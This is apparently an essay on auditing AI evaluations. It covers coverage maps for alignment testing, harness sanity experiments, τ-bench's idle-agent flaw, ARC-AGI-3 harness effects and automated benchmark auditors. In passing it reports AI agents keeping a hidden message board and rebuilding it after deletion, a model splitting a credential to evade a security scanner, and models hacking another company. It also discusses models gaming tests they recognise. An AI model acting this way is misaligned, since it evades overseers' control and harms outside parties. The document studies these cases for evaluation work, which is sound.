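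Each test draws the input values at random, records the input and output dimensions, and checks whether the model followed the higher authority, pointed out the conflict or did neither. A coverage target makes sense only for the inputs. An empty input bin means the evaluator has more testing to do, but an empty output bin may be good news, since the model may never have tried to exploit a weakness.

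The map reports two numbers for each bin. Coverage is the number of runs relative to a target, and the failure rate is the share of those runs that went wrong. Hollander gives three bins as an example in an earlier Foretellix post about training models to behave well under temptation:

| Agent's role | Temptation | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Profit | 0.5% | 23% |
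| Assistant | Self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
| Researcher | Reputation | 5.2% | 95% |

These numbers do not describe any real model, but they show why a reader needs both columns. If the target is 870 runs per bin, the chief-executive bin has 200 runs with one failure, and the assistant bin has 870 runs with ten. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.35% in the chief-executive bin but only 1.94% in the assistant bin. The chief-executive bin might therefore be more dangerous than the assistant bin, even though it has the lowest observed failure rate.

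**Refinement after an escape.** When a failure gets past the existing tests (an escape), Hollander recommends adding a new dimension or a new check, not just another test case. His example is a message board that OpenAI's agents secretly kept in an internal software repository from early May 2026. OpenAI wiped the repository in July without knowing about the board, and the agents rebuilt the board within days by another method. More runs of the old tests wouldn't have helped, because there was no check for such a board. He suggests adding a dimension for the ways agents can communicate with each other.

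New bins start empty and lower the coverage score, as they do in a chip's coverage plan. If a map has six dimensions of four values each and the tests have filled all 240 bins for pairs of values, a seventh four-value dimension adds 96 empty bins and lowers coverage from 100% to 71%. A team that treats the percentage as a target therefore has a reason to avoid discovering new dimensions, so an auditor should ask when the team last expanded the map and which incident prompted it.

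After the speedrun incident, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed low in severity. Hollander objects that replays stay close to known incidents. He would generate new situations across the map, with extra runs around the incident, and use an independent check to measure what the monitor misses. After training the model on its weak bins, he would test it on situations left out of the training.

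He also recommends testing the model without the monitor, the monitor without the model (for instance, on recorded violations) and then both together. A replay with the monitor switched on can't show whether the model itself has improved.

Hollander describes his proposal as "A methodology import argument, not a result". He is confident about the method's record with chips and autonomous vehicles, but says its use for AI alignment rests on analogy. Foretellix also sells verification tools. A developer could test the proposal by building two suites on the same budget, one with a map and one without, and comparing how many later incidents each would have caught.

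### How many runs a map needs

Hollander's first sketch of a map for alignment has six dimensions: the type of temptation, what the model knows, complicating factors, the agent's role, the severity of the harm and the principle at stake. If each has four values, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 full combinations. The six dimensions form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 15 × 16 = 240 pairwise bins.

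The table shows the fewest runs that put at least 30 in every bin.

| What the bins count | Bins | Bins that one run fills | Fewest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 24 | 6 | 120 |
| Pairs of values | 240 | 15 | 480 |
| Groups of three values | 1,280 | 20 | 1,920 |
| Full combinations | 4,096 | 1 | 122,880 |

The pairwise design is much cheaper because each run counts towards all 15 pairs of dimensions. The 240 bins need 240 × 30 = 7,200 entries, which takes 7,200/15 = 480 runs. If a long agent run costs $10, the pairwise design costs $4,800 and the full crossing about $1.2 million. Hollander recommends starting with pairs, or even single values, and drawing everything else at random.

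Reaching the minimum of 480 runs takes planning. Uniform random draws would average 30 runs per bin, but nearly half the bins would have fewer. A known 32-run design includes each pair of values exactly twice, so repeating it 15 times gives 30 runs for each pair. But repeating it unchanged covers only 32 of the 4,096 full combinations. Shuffling the labels of the values before each repetition keeps the pairs balanced and adds new combinations.

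Even then, a pairwise design can miss a failure that requires more than two conditions. Suppose a model always fails when four particular values occur together and never otherwise. That combination comes up in about 1 in 256 runs, or roughly twice in 480. Each pairwise bin that contains two of the four values would have about two failures in 30, and an evaluator might dismiss them as noise. Comparing the failed runs could reveal what they have in common. The evaluator could then test every combination of values for only those four dimensions. With 30 runs per combination, that takes 256 × 30 = 7,680 runs.

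**What 30 clean runs prove.** If a model's true failure rate in a bin is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

So a bin can be full and show no failures even though the model fails nearly one time in ten. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean runs per bin, or at least 4,784 runs for the pairwise design. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995 per bin.

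The 95% also applies to one bin at a time. If the true failure rate were 9.5% in all 240 bins, about 12 of them would still show no failures in 30 runs. An auditor who declares the bins with no failures safe will make some mistakes even if every test is fair.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent draws from the situations the bin represents. Thirty attempts at one prompt don't meet that condition, because they measure only how much the model varies on that prompt. For the published Model Spec results, OpenAI took 20 responses to each prompt. This gives up to 11,920 responses per model, but from only 596 situations, with two or three situations for a typical clause.

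### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that nobody has a complete specification to derive the dimensions from. Hollander (2025) agrees in *Spec bugs*, and thinks gaps in specifications may be the biggest cause of failure in autonomous machines. He describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement, probably because nobody had thought that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

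He replies that verification is never complete in any field, and that its aim is to remove as much risk as possible with the people and computers available. Mixing many dimensions at random can produce situations that nobody planned. In one accident, a self-driving car and a fire engine collided while the engine was on the wrong side of the road and running a red light. A tester might have thought of either condition but not the two together. Checking for warning signs, such as near-collisions, can also expose a gap before it causes harm.

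An incomplete map can still be useful, but that doesn't make its coverage percentage a measure of safety. The percentage depends on the dimensions the evaluator chose, and another evaluator could get a different figure for the same tests by choosing different ones.

Models also differ from hardware in having internal randomness, so a hit in an AI coverage map is only a sample of the agent's behaviour. Hollander notes that engineers already do much of their checking of autonomous vehicles statistically, for example by comparing near-collisions per kilometre from week to week. The same approach works for agents, but it takes far more runs than a chip team needs to fill a bin.

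The hardest dimensions to include are the ones nobody has thought of. Hollander suggests looking for them in the written reasoning of current models, which can show what a model treats as an obstacle and whether it considered asking the user. He would use this reasoning to build maps, not to train models, and he warns that models may not stay so open. In one of OpenAI's cases, the model wrote in its comments to the user that it was splitting up a credential to get past a security scanner. The evaluators would have had much less to work with if it had done this silently.

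If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, it can pass in every coverage bin and still act differently outside tests. The most important dimension to cover would then be whether the model thinks it is being tested, and an evaluation can reliably sample only the cases where it does.

Hollander replies by distinguishing safety from security. In safety work, harm comes from accidents, so a failure rate is a useful prediction. If a model fails in 1 of 10,000 ordinary uses, a million uses will produce about 100 failures. In security work, an adversary searches for the one weakness that works and then uses it every time, so the average rate has very little predictive value. He treats a capable, already misaligned model as a security problem, because it may cheat in the tests to achieve its goals. He treats a mostly aligned model that makes mistakes under unusual pressure as a safety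 problem, and he expects coverage to help most with problems of this kind.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked another company, Hugging Face. The models were too driven to finish their task, a problem Hollander would add to a coverage map. He considers the failure to contain them just as important, but accepts that coverage helps less with containment.

The distinction is sound, but applying it requires knowing which kind of model one has, which the evaluation is supposed to help establish. A partial check is to run pairs of situations that differ only in signs of testing, such as an obviously artificial company name or a mention of a score. If the model behaves better when the signs are present, its results in the rest of the map are probably too favourable. Equal behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

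## Running the harness on cases with known answers

Some faults in a harness appear only when its parts work together. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, includes requests that an agent should refuse, and its grader compares the final database with the correct one. Someone reading either part alone would probably approve it, but together they pass an agent that does nothing on those requests. The quickest way to discover this is to run such an agent. An auditor can test any harness the same way, by giving it attempts whose correct score the auditor already knows.

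### Seven experiments in order of cost

The first five experiments need no calls to the model under test, although the fifth takes someone's time to prepare. The last two require full runs of a real agent.

| Experiment | Procedure | Expected result | Likely meaning of any other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | Return an empty answer and change nothing | 0%, or a higher score that the documentation explains | Some tasks reward inaction, or the grader passes attempts without checking them |
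| Random guesser | Choose options or legal actions at random, with many seeds | The chance rate, such as 25% with four options | Above chance, the answers are guessable; below it, the harness misreads some answers |
| Reference solution | Run every supplied solution through the whole harness | 100% | The solution, environment or grader is broken |
| Checks switched off | Replay a saved attempt with the grader disabled and compare the logs | The same prompts, files and commands, and no verdicts | The grader affects the task, or the harness invents verdicts |
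| Known-wrong solution | Put one fault into a correct solution | A fail | The grader can't detect that fault |
| Repeated identical run | Regrade saved attempts, then rerun the agent with nothing changed | Identical verdicts from regrading; modest variation between reruns | The grader is unstable, or one problem affects many tasks |
| Changed resource limits | Rerun the agent with more memory, processors or time | A score within the normal variation | The limits decide some of the verdicts |

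Zhu and colleagues' checklist recommends that benchmark developers publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. OSWorld and KernelBench had no such published score when the researchers assessed them. A random guesser can also expose faults in the harness by scoring below chance. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options and the harness can't read the letter D, the guesser scores about 19% instead of 25%.

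**Reference solution.** OSWorld has no automatic solutions for its tasks, so an auditor would have to write them before running this experiment.

Litterick and colleagues test testbenches by running them again with the checks switched off. For an AI harness, a script should replay a saved attempt in both runs, because a live model might act differently the second time even if the grader had no effect on it. If some of the sandbox's starting files disappear when the grader is off, the harness has been putting grading material where the agent can read it. If the harness still prints a score, it is filling in verdicts that no grader produced.

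*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested τ-bench's grader on known-wrong solutions by replaying saved attempts. A successful attempt scored 1, but the same attempt scored 0 when one database entry was corrupted. An attempt with a wrong required answer also scored 0. The grader can therefore detect a wrong action, but the experiment doesn't show how it scores an agent that takes no action.

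**Repeated identical run.** Unless the grader is a language model, regrading the same saved attempt should never change the verdict. Rerunning the agent can change it, because agents behave differently from run to run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output as predictable as possible.

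When the score from a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A 2-point improvement based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and using a statistical power calculation to decide how many runs are needed.

The auditor can also check whether the variation is larger than it should be. If task *i* passes with probability *pᵢ* and the *N* tasks vary independently, then:

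standard deviation of the score = √(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *N*

Suppose 60 of 100 tasks always give the same result and the other 40 each pass half the time. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the score across repeated runs should be √(40 × 0.25)/100, or about 3.2 points. If the measured value is 8 points, many tasks are probably failing together, perhaps because of an API outage.

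### The idle agent on τ-bench

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. In each task, a language model plays a customer. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written company policy and uses tools to read or change a database. The grader compares the final database with the one the reference actions produce. For some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's replies contain required text.

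The idle agent therefore passes any task in which the correct actions change nothing and no text is required. This is true of 19 of the 50 airline tasks, so the agent scores 38% on them. Zhu and colleagues found that it scored 6% on the retail tasks.

The idle agent's lead over the GPT-4o agent is less certain. The GPT-4o agent scored 35% in their comparison, but Sierra's *tau bench*, the benchmark's code repository, lists a GPT-4o agent at 42% on the airline tasks, so the ranking depends on which result one uses. The retail figure is also uncertain. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The two teams may have used different versions of the tasks.

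The idle agent does even better on τ-bench's reliability measure, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task *k* times in a row. An ordinary agent's score falls as *k* rises, but the idle agent behaves the same way every time, so its score stays at 38%.

Impossible requests are still worth testing, because an agent that gives in to the customer changes the database and fails. The problem is counting them in the same total as the other tasks. With separate totals, the idle agent would score 100% on the 19 tasks it passes and 0% on the other 31.

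Several groups have since corrected τ-bench, mostly for other faults. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) audited both sets of tasks and found reference answers that break the benchmark's policy. One retail answer exchanges an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. One airline answer gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the policy requires changing or cancelling the reservation first.

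Running the reference solution can't reveal these errors. The grader builds the expected database from the reference actions, so those actions always pass. An auditor needs to check the reference actions against the policy separately, for example with a script that looks for exchanges where the old and new item numbers match.

Correcting an answer can even raise the idle agent's score. In the certificate task, the customer doesn't want to change or cancel the flight, so the corrected answer is to issue nothing. The database then stays the same, and the idle agent passes a task it used to fail, unless the task also requires some text.

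Princeton University's agent leaderboard instead removed tasks. Its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Its stated reasons for excluding tasks include wrong answers, contradictions with the policy, vague descriptions and dates in the past, but not that an idle agent can pass. *TAU-bench Airline* reports that in December 2025 the leaderboard also withdrew one scaffold's results because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

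In March 2026, Sierra released a new version. According to its *𝜏³-Bench*, the release includes fixes from Amazon's audit and from other users, including Anthropic. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes the new grading rules. For 112 of the 114 retail tasks, the grader can now combine the database check with written statements that a language model judges, but only 40 tasks have such statements. The airline tasks keep the database and required-text checks.

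The airline tasks therefore still use the rule that let the idle agent pass. The idle agent's score on them now depends on how many of the corrected tasks require a database change or text. Users can find that score by running the idle agent again.

### Mutation testing

One known-wrong solution shows only whether the grader catches one fault. Mutation testing systematically checks the grader against many faults, as Du and colleagues did with KernelBench. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a > in place of a ≥. The grader catches a mutant by failing it.

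Some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, changing "count > 0" to "count ≠ 0" makes no difference if the count can never be negative. No grader should fail these equivalent mutants, so the score leaves them out:

mutation score = mutants caught / (mutants made − equivalent mutants)

Suppose an auditor makes 50 mutants of the reference solution for the invented sales task. Five are equivalent to the original, and the grader catches 36. The mutation score is 36/(50 − 5), or 80%, and nine mutants survive. The auditor reads them and finds four causes:

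| Survivors | What the mutants do | Why they pass | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Crash on a month without sales or leave it out | Every month in the test file has sales | Add an empty month |
| 2 | Add January of one year to January of the next | The test file covers one year | Add a second year |
| 2 | Ignore the cents in each record | The grader accepts totals within 1% | Require exact totals |
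| 1 | Prints the months in another order | The prompt doesn't specify an order | None |

The last survivor is a correct program, so failing it would be unfair. Leaving it out raises the score to 36/44, or 82%. The first four survivors share one cause, so a single new test file could catch them all and raise the score to 40/44, or 91%. The list of survivors is more useful than the percentage because the auditor can use it to decide which tests to add.

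A grader that catches 80% of mutants may catch a different share of the wrong programs that AI agents write, because mutants contain small errors, whereas an agent may misunderstand the task or leave out a whole feature.

A person often has to decide whether a surviving mutant is equivalent, and a team could abuse that judgment to raise its score. If the team behind the sales task called all nine survivors equivalent, its score would rise to 36/36, or 100%. An auditor should ask for a written reason for each mutant a team excludes.

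The method also works for tasks that don't involve writing a program. For a flight booking, the auditor can start with the correct final database and make copies with the wrong date, the wrong passenger, a duplicate booking or an unrelated deletion. The deletion tests whether the grader checks records other than the booking.

### How far the setup can move a score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that changed only the computing resources available to the agent. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Its system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the task's specified memory, so even a brief spike could end an attempt, while the leaderboard's system was more lenient.

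Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points across that range. Allowing up to three times the specified resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than the noise because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

When the resource limit was raised from three times the specified amount to no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes would explain less than half of that rise even if every one had become a pass. The extra resources also let the agent use methods that needed them. In one statistics task, some models start by installing large software packages and run out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much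 less memory, so a memory limit can change which model scores higher.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic rigorously tested only its own models. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match.

**Memory between moves.** In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so that the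 model can continue.

These are the best scores on each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table compares the two harnesses at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
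| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness also affects how much reasoning effort seems to matter. Scores vary by 45 points across effort levels on the Standard harness but by only 3 on the Provider Adapter.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, with the 7.8% from the Standard one, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points rather than 92.

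### Telling a fault from a difference in setup

A harness has a fault if it breaks its own stated rules or gives verdicts that are wrong under those rules. If a setting works as documented and produces a test that someone could reasonably want, it is a legitimate choice, and the developer should report it next to the score.

By this definition, killing an attempt for a momentary memory spike is a fault if the specified memory was meant only as a recommendation. A firm, published memory limit is a choice, because it tests whether an agent can work within limited memory. ARC Prize's two harnesses are also a choice. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

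Settings that few users notice are harder to classify. τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that they treat the same mistake differently. One ends the attempt if the agent writes a badly formatted tool call, while another lets it continue. The official code for τ²-bench removes a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that this lowered scores by 3 to 5 points in tests, compared with keeping the reasoning from the latest turn. Two published τ²-bench scores may therefore differ only because of this setting.

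An auditor can ask the harness's owner what a setting should do before showing them how it affects the scores, so the answer is less likely to depend on which model benefits.

Users of Terminal-Bench can now tell from its version number what to do with old results when an owner changes a setting. If the first number changes, they need to run new attempts. If the second changes, they need to regrade the old ones, and if the third changes, they need to do neither. New resource limits change the first number. The limits in version 4.0 follow Anthropic's method, and agents get eight hours for every task.

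### Choosing and reading trajectories

These experiments can show that something is wrong without showing where. To find the cause, someone usually has to read trajectories, perhaps with a language model doing a first pass. An evaluation can produce thousands of them, so the auditor has to choose which to read.

Outliers are the best place to start. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for easy tasks that agents always fail, because those tasks may be impossible. They also suggest looking for agents that succeed only on hard tasks, because those tasks may have a shortcut. The auditor should judge difficulty by something other than agents' results, such as how long the task takes a person. Tasks that no agent has passed are also worth reading. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had several, and according to Terminal-Bench (2026), none remained unsolved after the repairs for version 2.1.

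Outliers are a poor guide to how common faults are. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions where one system's confident answers were marked wrong. It acknowledges that the overall error rate is unknown and that measuring it would take a random sample. An auditor should therefore also read some random trajectories, including successful ones. If 60 random trajectories contain no harness faults, the true rate is probably below 5%.

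In *CUADebug* (2026), six trained researchers studied failures by agents that operate computers. They first confirmed what had gone wrong at the end, then worked backwards to the earliest step that introduced the error. Each conclusion needed evidence, such as an error message or a mismatch between what the agent intended and what the screen showed. A harness auditor can trace a failure the same way, then check whether the agent had correct information at the step where the error began and whether its tools worked as described.

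In a long trajectory, the steps that change something deserve attention first. Cuadron and colleagues found that such steps make up about 14–18% of the total on τ-bench. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. The difference is partly due to τ-bench's grading, which checks the database, and a lookup can't alter that.

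**GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.** OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when it had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. In the attempts OpenAI examined, the model seemed confused, spending a long time on each move and making little progress.

OpenAI then noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to use compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

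OpenAI benefits from a higher score, and ARC Prize deliberately kept its harness simple, so the original setup was arguably a design choice rather than a fault. But anyone who took the original score as a measure of how the model performs in OpenAI's products would have been badly misled. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

OpenAI could tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the harness was at fault only by changing the harness and running the games again. Reading the attempts wasn't enough, because a confused agent can look the same in a trajectory in either case. ARC Prize had read similar attempts by an earlier model and described that model's shortcomings, and OpenAI's first impression of GPT-5.6 Sol was much the same.

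## Using language models as auditors

A human audit mainly requires expert time. OpenAI's check of SWE-bench Pro took 1,430 engineer reviews, and every new benchmark needs similar work. In April and May 2026, three research groups published tools that use language models for much of this work. BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit look for contradictions between a task's files. BenchJack looks for ways to score without doing the task, then runs them to see whether they work.

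### How an automated audit works

BenchGuard comes from Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, and Auto Benchmark Audit from Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. The two tools follow much the same procedure:

1. Gather the task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment.
2. Check each of these against the others.
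3. For every contradiction, cite the file, and if possible the line, and suggest a repair.
4. Rate how severe the fault is.
5. Pass the findings to a person.

The second step matters most, because a fault may not be visible in any single file. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis problems, asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. The grader searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so it fails an agent that follows the instruction. In another task, the instruction names one data file but the reference solution reads a different one. Human reviewers had missed both faults in several rounds of review. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who write tasks become attached to their own solutions and stop noticing what they have left out.

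Rating severity is harder, because the auditor has to separate unfair tasks from difficult ones. Auto Benchmark Audit prompts its model to imagine giving the instruction, without the tests, to five competent developers. If most of them would write code that the tests reject, the task has a fault. The fault is minor if a developer could find the expected approach with deliberate work, and major if no amount of expertise would be enough. A task that is clear but very hard has no fault. The rating depends on one model's prediction of what developers would write.

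**Static and trajectory audits.** A static audit reads only the task's files, so a developer can run it before release. A trajectory audit also reads recorded attempts and test output, which can reveal a changed website or a test that fails silently. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran both kinds on eight benchmarks. On average, the share of tasks rated as having a major fault was 8.5 percentage points higher in the trajectory audit, and the static audit rated only 53% of those tasks major. The researchers take this overlap as support for static audits, but it also means that the static audit missed or downgraded nearly half of the tasks that the trajectory audit rated major. Some faults, such as leaked tests, showed up mainly in the static audit.

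Extra evidence can also make an auditor worse. Most of BenchGuard's models found more of the known defects in ScienceAgentBench when they could read agents' complete programs. On BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, they could read only short summaries of the attempts. With these summaries, Gemini 3.0 Flash's exact matches with known defects rose from 46% to 67%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 54% to 33%. An attempt shows only one interpretation of the task, and a summary may bias the auditor towards that interpretation without giving enough detail to test it.

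### BenchGuard

BenchGuard puts all of a task's files into one prompt and runs fixed automatic checks. It sorts defects into four categories, with 14 subcategories.

| Category | Typical defects |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | The reference solution uses the wrong method, data or output format |
| Evaluation | The grader checks something the task didn't ask for, rejects valid answers or has the wrong tolerance |
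| Instruction | The task omits necessary information, contradicts another file or is impossible |
| Environment | A package is missing, a file path is wrong or the task needs more resources than it gets |

When a defect could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, BenchGuard assigns it to the instruction. This is partly why incomplete instructions make up more than half of its findings on BIXBench. The model gives each finding a confidence between 0 and 1, and BenchGuard labels findings at 0.8 or above "Confirmed". That label can mislead because nobody has confirmed the finding at that stage. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean 80% of such findings are right.

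The audits of ScienceAgentBench found 12 defects that the benchmark's team confirmed, even though nine subject experts had helped validate the benchmark before its release. The team's confirmation is good evidence that the defects are real. Their effect on scores may be small. The team later released a repaired version, and scores in the five published comparisons, all for small open models, shifted by between −1.9 and +2.0 percentage points.

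BIXBench allowed a more independent test. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The revised set comes from Phylo, a company where some of the BenchGuard team work, but according to the paper the experts revised the tasks independently of BenchGuard. Five models then audited the 50 tasks.

| Findings counted | Expert issues matched exactly |
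|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 13 of 24 (54.2%) |
| Any of the five models | 20 of 24 (83.3%) |
| At least two models agree | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| At least three models agree | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |

The five audits together took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38. To get the 83.3%, however, someone has to read all 383 findings the models reported. From the published counts, 111 of these matched an expert issue at least partly. Tu and colleagues judged another 24 to be strong possible contradictions, or five distinct faults after removing duplicates. The other 248 (65%) were neither. Some were requests for harmless clarifications, and many were objections to defensible scientific choices or criticisms of the grader that didn't show it affected a score.

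Tu and colleagues sorted all 272 unmatched findings in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each. Someone who didn't know the tool or the benchmark would probably need longer.

A language model also decided which findings matched which expert issues. The 83.3% figure used Gemini 3.0 Flash as the judge. With GPT-5.4 it is 19 of 24 (79.2%), and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 of 24 (70.8%). Tu and colleagues checked the exact matches behind the 83.3% by hand and found none wrong, so the other judges may have been stricter.

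All five models also flagged a fault that the experts had not addressed. One task is to find all genes that differ significantly between two groups, but the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction doesn't mention. An agent that analyses every sample could get a different answer and fail.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

Auto Benchmark Audit uses agents instead of a single prompt. A collector agent downloads the benchmark and records where each task's files are, and an auditor agent then opens the files with ordinary command-line tools. For the main study, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold to audit 168 benchmarks. They took the benchmarks from five companies' reports on new models and from papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

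The static audit rated 8,819 of 34,285 tasks, or 25.7%, as having a major issue. Another 15.1% had only minor ones.

| Domain | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major issue |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
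| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Some of the findings are easy for an outsider to check. A question in MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, shows Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* and asks what kind of building the artist made it for. The answer key lists a royal palace. The fresco is in the convent of San Marco in Florence, so a model that recognises it and chooses "religious institution" loses the point.

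The researchers audited a sample of each large benchmark, usually 200 tasks, so the 25.7% figure depends partly on which benchmarks they included and how many tasks they took from each.

The rate of major issues in safety and alignment, 42.2% overall, also varies widely between benchmarks. Seven of the 22 benchmarks account for about three-quarters of the tasks with major issues, and the combined rate for the other 15 is about a fifth. The auditor flagged 197 of 200 tasks in one benchmark and 115 of 116 in another. Rates that high suggest a cause shared by every task, such as a flaw in the common grader, but they could also come from one misunderstanding that the auditor repeated across tasks. In either case, a person can learn more by investigating the shared cause than by reading the findings task by task.

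Wang, Bianchi and colleagues suggest that safety tasks do badly because they often need multi-part answers, which require rubrics or model judges to grade. That would explain why about half of the issues in this domain concern grading. Safety benchmarks also contain more questions that reasonable people disagree on, and an auditor might treat such disagreement as a fault.

### How accurate the findings are

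An auditor's accuracy is described by its recall, the share of real faults that it finds, and its precision, the share of its findings that are real. Measuring either one properly would take a complete list of the faults in a benchmark, which doesn't exist, so Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used several partial lists and some human review. Under strict matching, a finding counts only if it identifies the same cause as the known issue. Looser matching also counts findings that point to roughly the right place.

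| Validation set | Known issues | Findings | Recall, strict / looser | Precision, strict / looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs proposed by Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers | 21 | 24 | 66.7% / 81.0% | 58.3% / 70.8% |
| Expert revisions to BIXBench | 24 | 28 | 62.5% / 79.2% | 50.0% / 71.4% |
| Confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 27 | 83.3% / 91.7% | 40.7% / 51.9% |
| Human review of major findings, 12 benchmarks | – | 56 | – | 73% / 91% |
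| Human review of minor findings, same benchmarks | – | 30 | – | 63% / 83% |
| Human review of major findings, SWE-bench Verified, with trajectories | – | 25 | – | 92% / 96% |

The precision figures in the first three rows are lower bounds, provided that the matches are correct. On Terminal-Bench 2, 14 of the 24 findings matched a repair that the maintainers had proposed. The other ten may be false alarms or real faults that the maintainers overlooked. If five of them were real, precision would be 19/24, or 79%, instead of 58.3%. The researchers also reviewed 11 findings on tasks that the maintainers hadn't touched and judged eight of them fully correct.

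Recall measured against a partial list may overstate a tool's recall of all faults, because maintainers tend to notice the faults that cause obvious trouble, and a tool may find those more easily too. Recall also depends on which faults are included in the list. The maintainers' proposal changed 22 tasks, but Wang, Bianchi and colleagues left out four whose repairs concerned resource limits or the reference solution. The tool had found nothing on those four, so counting them as one missed issue each would lower strict recall from 67% (14/21) to 56% (14/25). There is a good case for counting at least some of them, since a memory limit that crashes a correct program is surely a fault in the benchmark. Among the listed issues, the tool also missed the database task whose grader had an unstated requirement that a file remain unchanged.

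**Discovery sets.** The 83.3% recall on ScienceAgentBench is the least informative figure. The 12 defects on that list came from BenchGuard's own audits, so the list excludes any fault BenchGuard missed. BenchGuard's five models together find all 12 with the help of agents' programs, which shows that the tool can find its own discoveries again. Tu and colleagues say the list isn't an independent measure of recall. The list is a somewhat better test for Auto Benchmark Audit, but both tools rely on similar models and probably miss similar defects.

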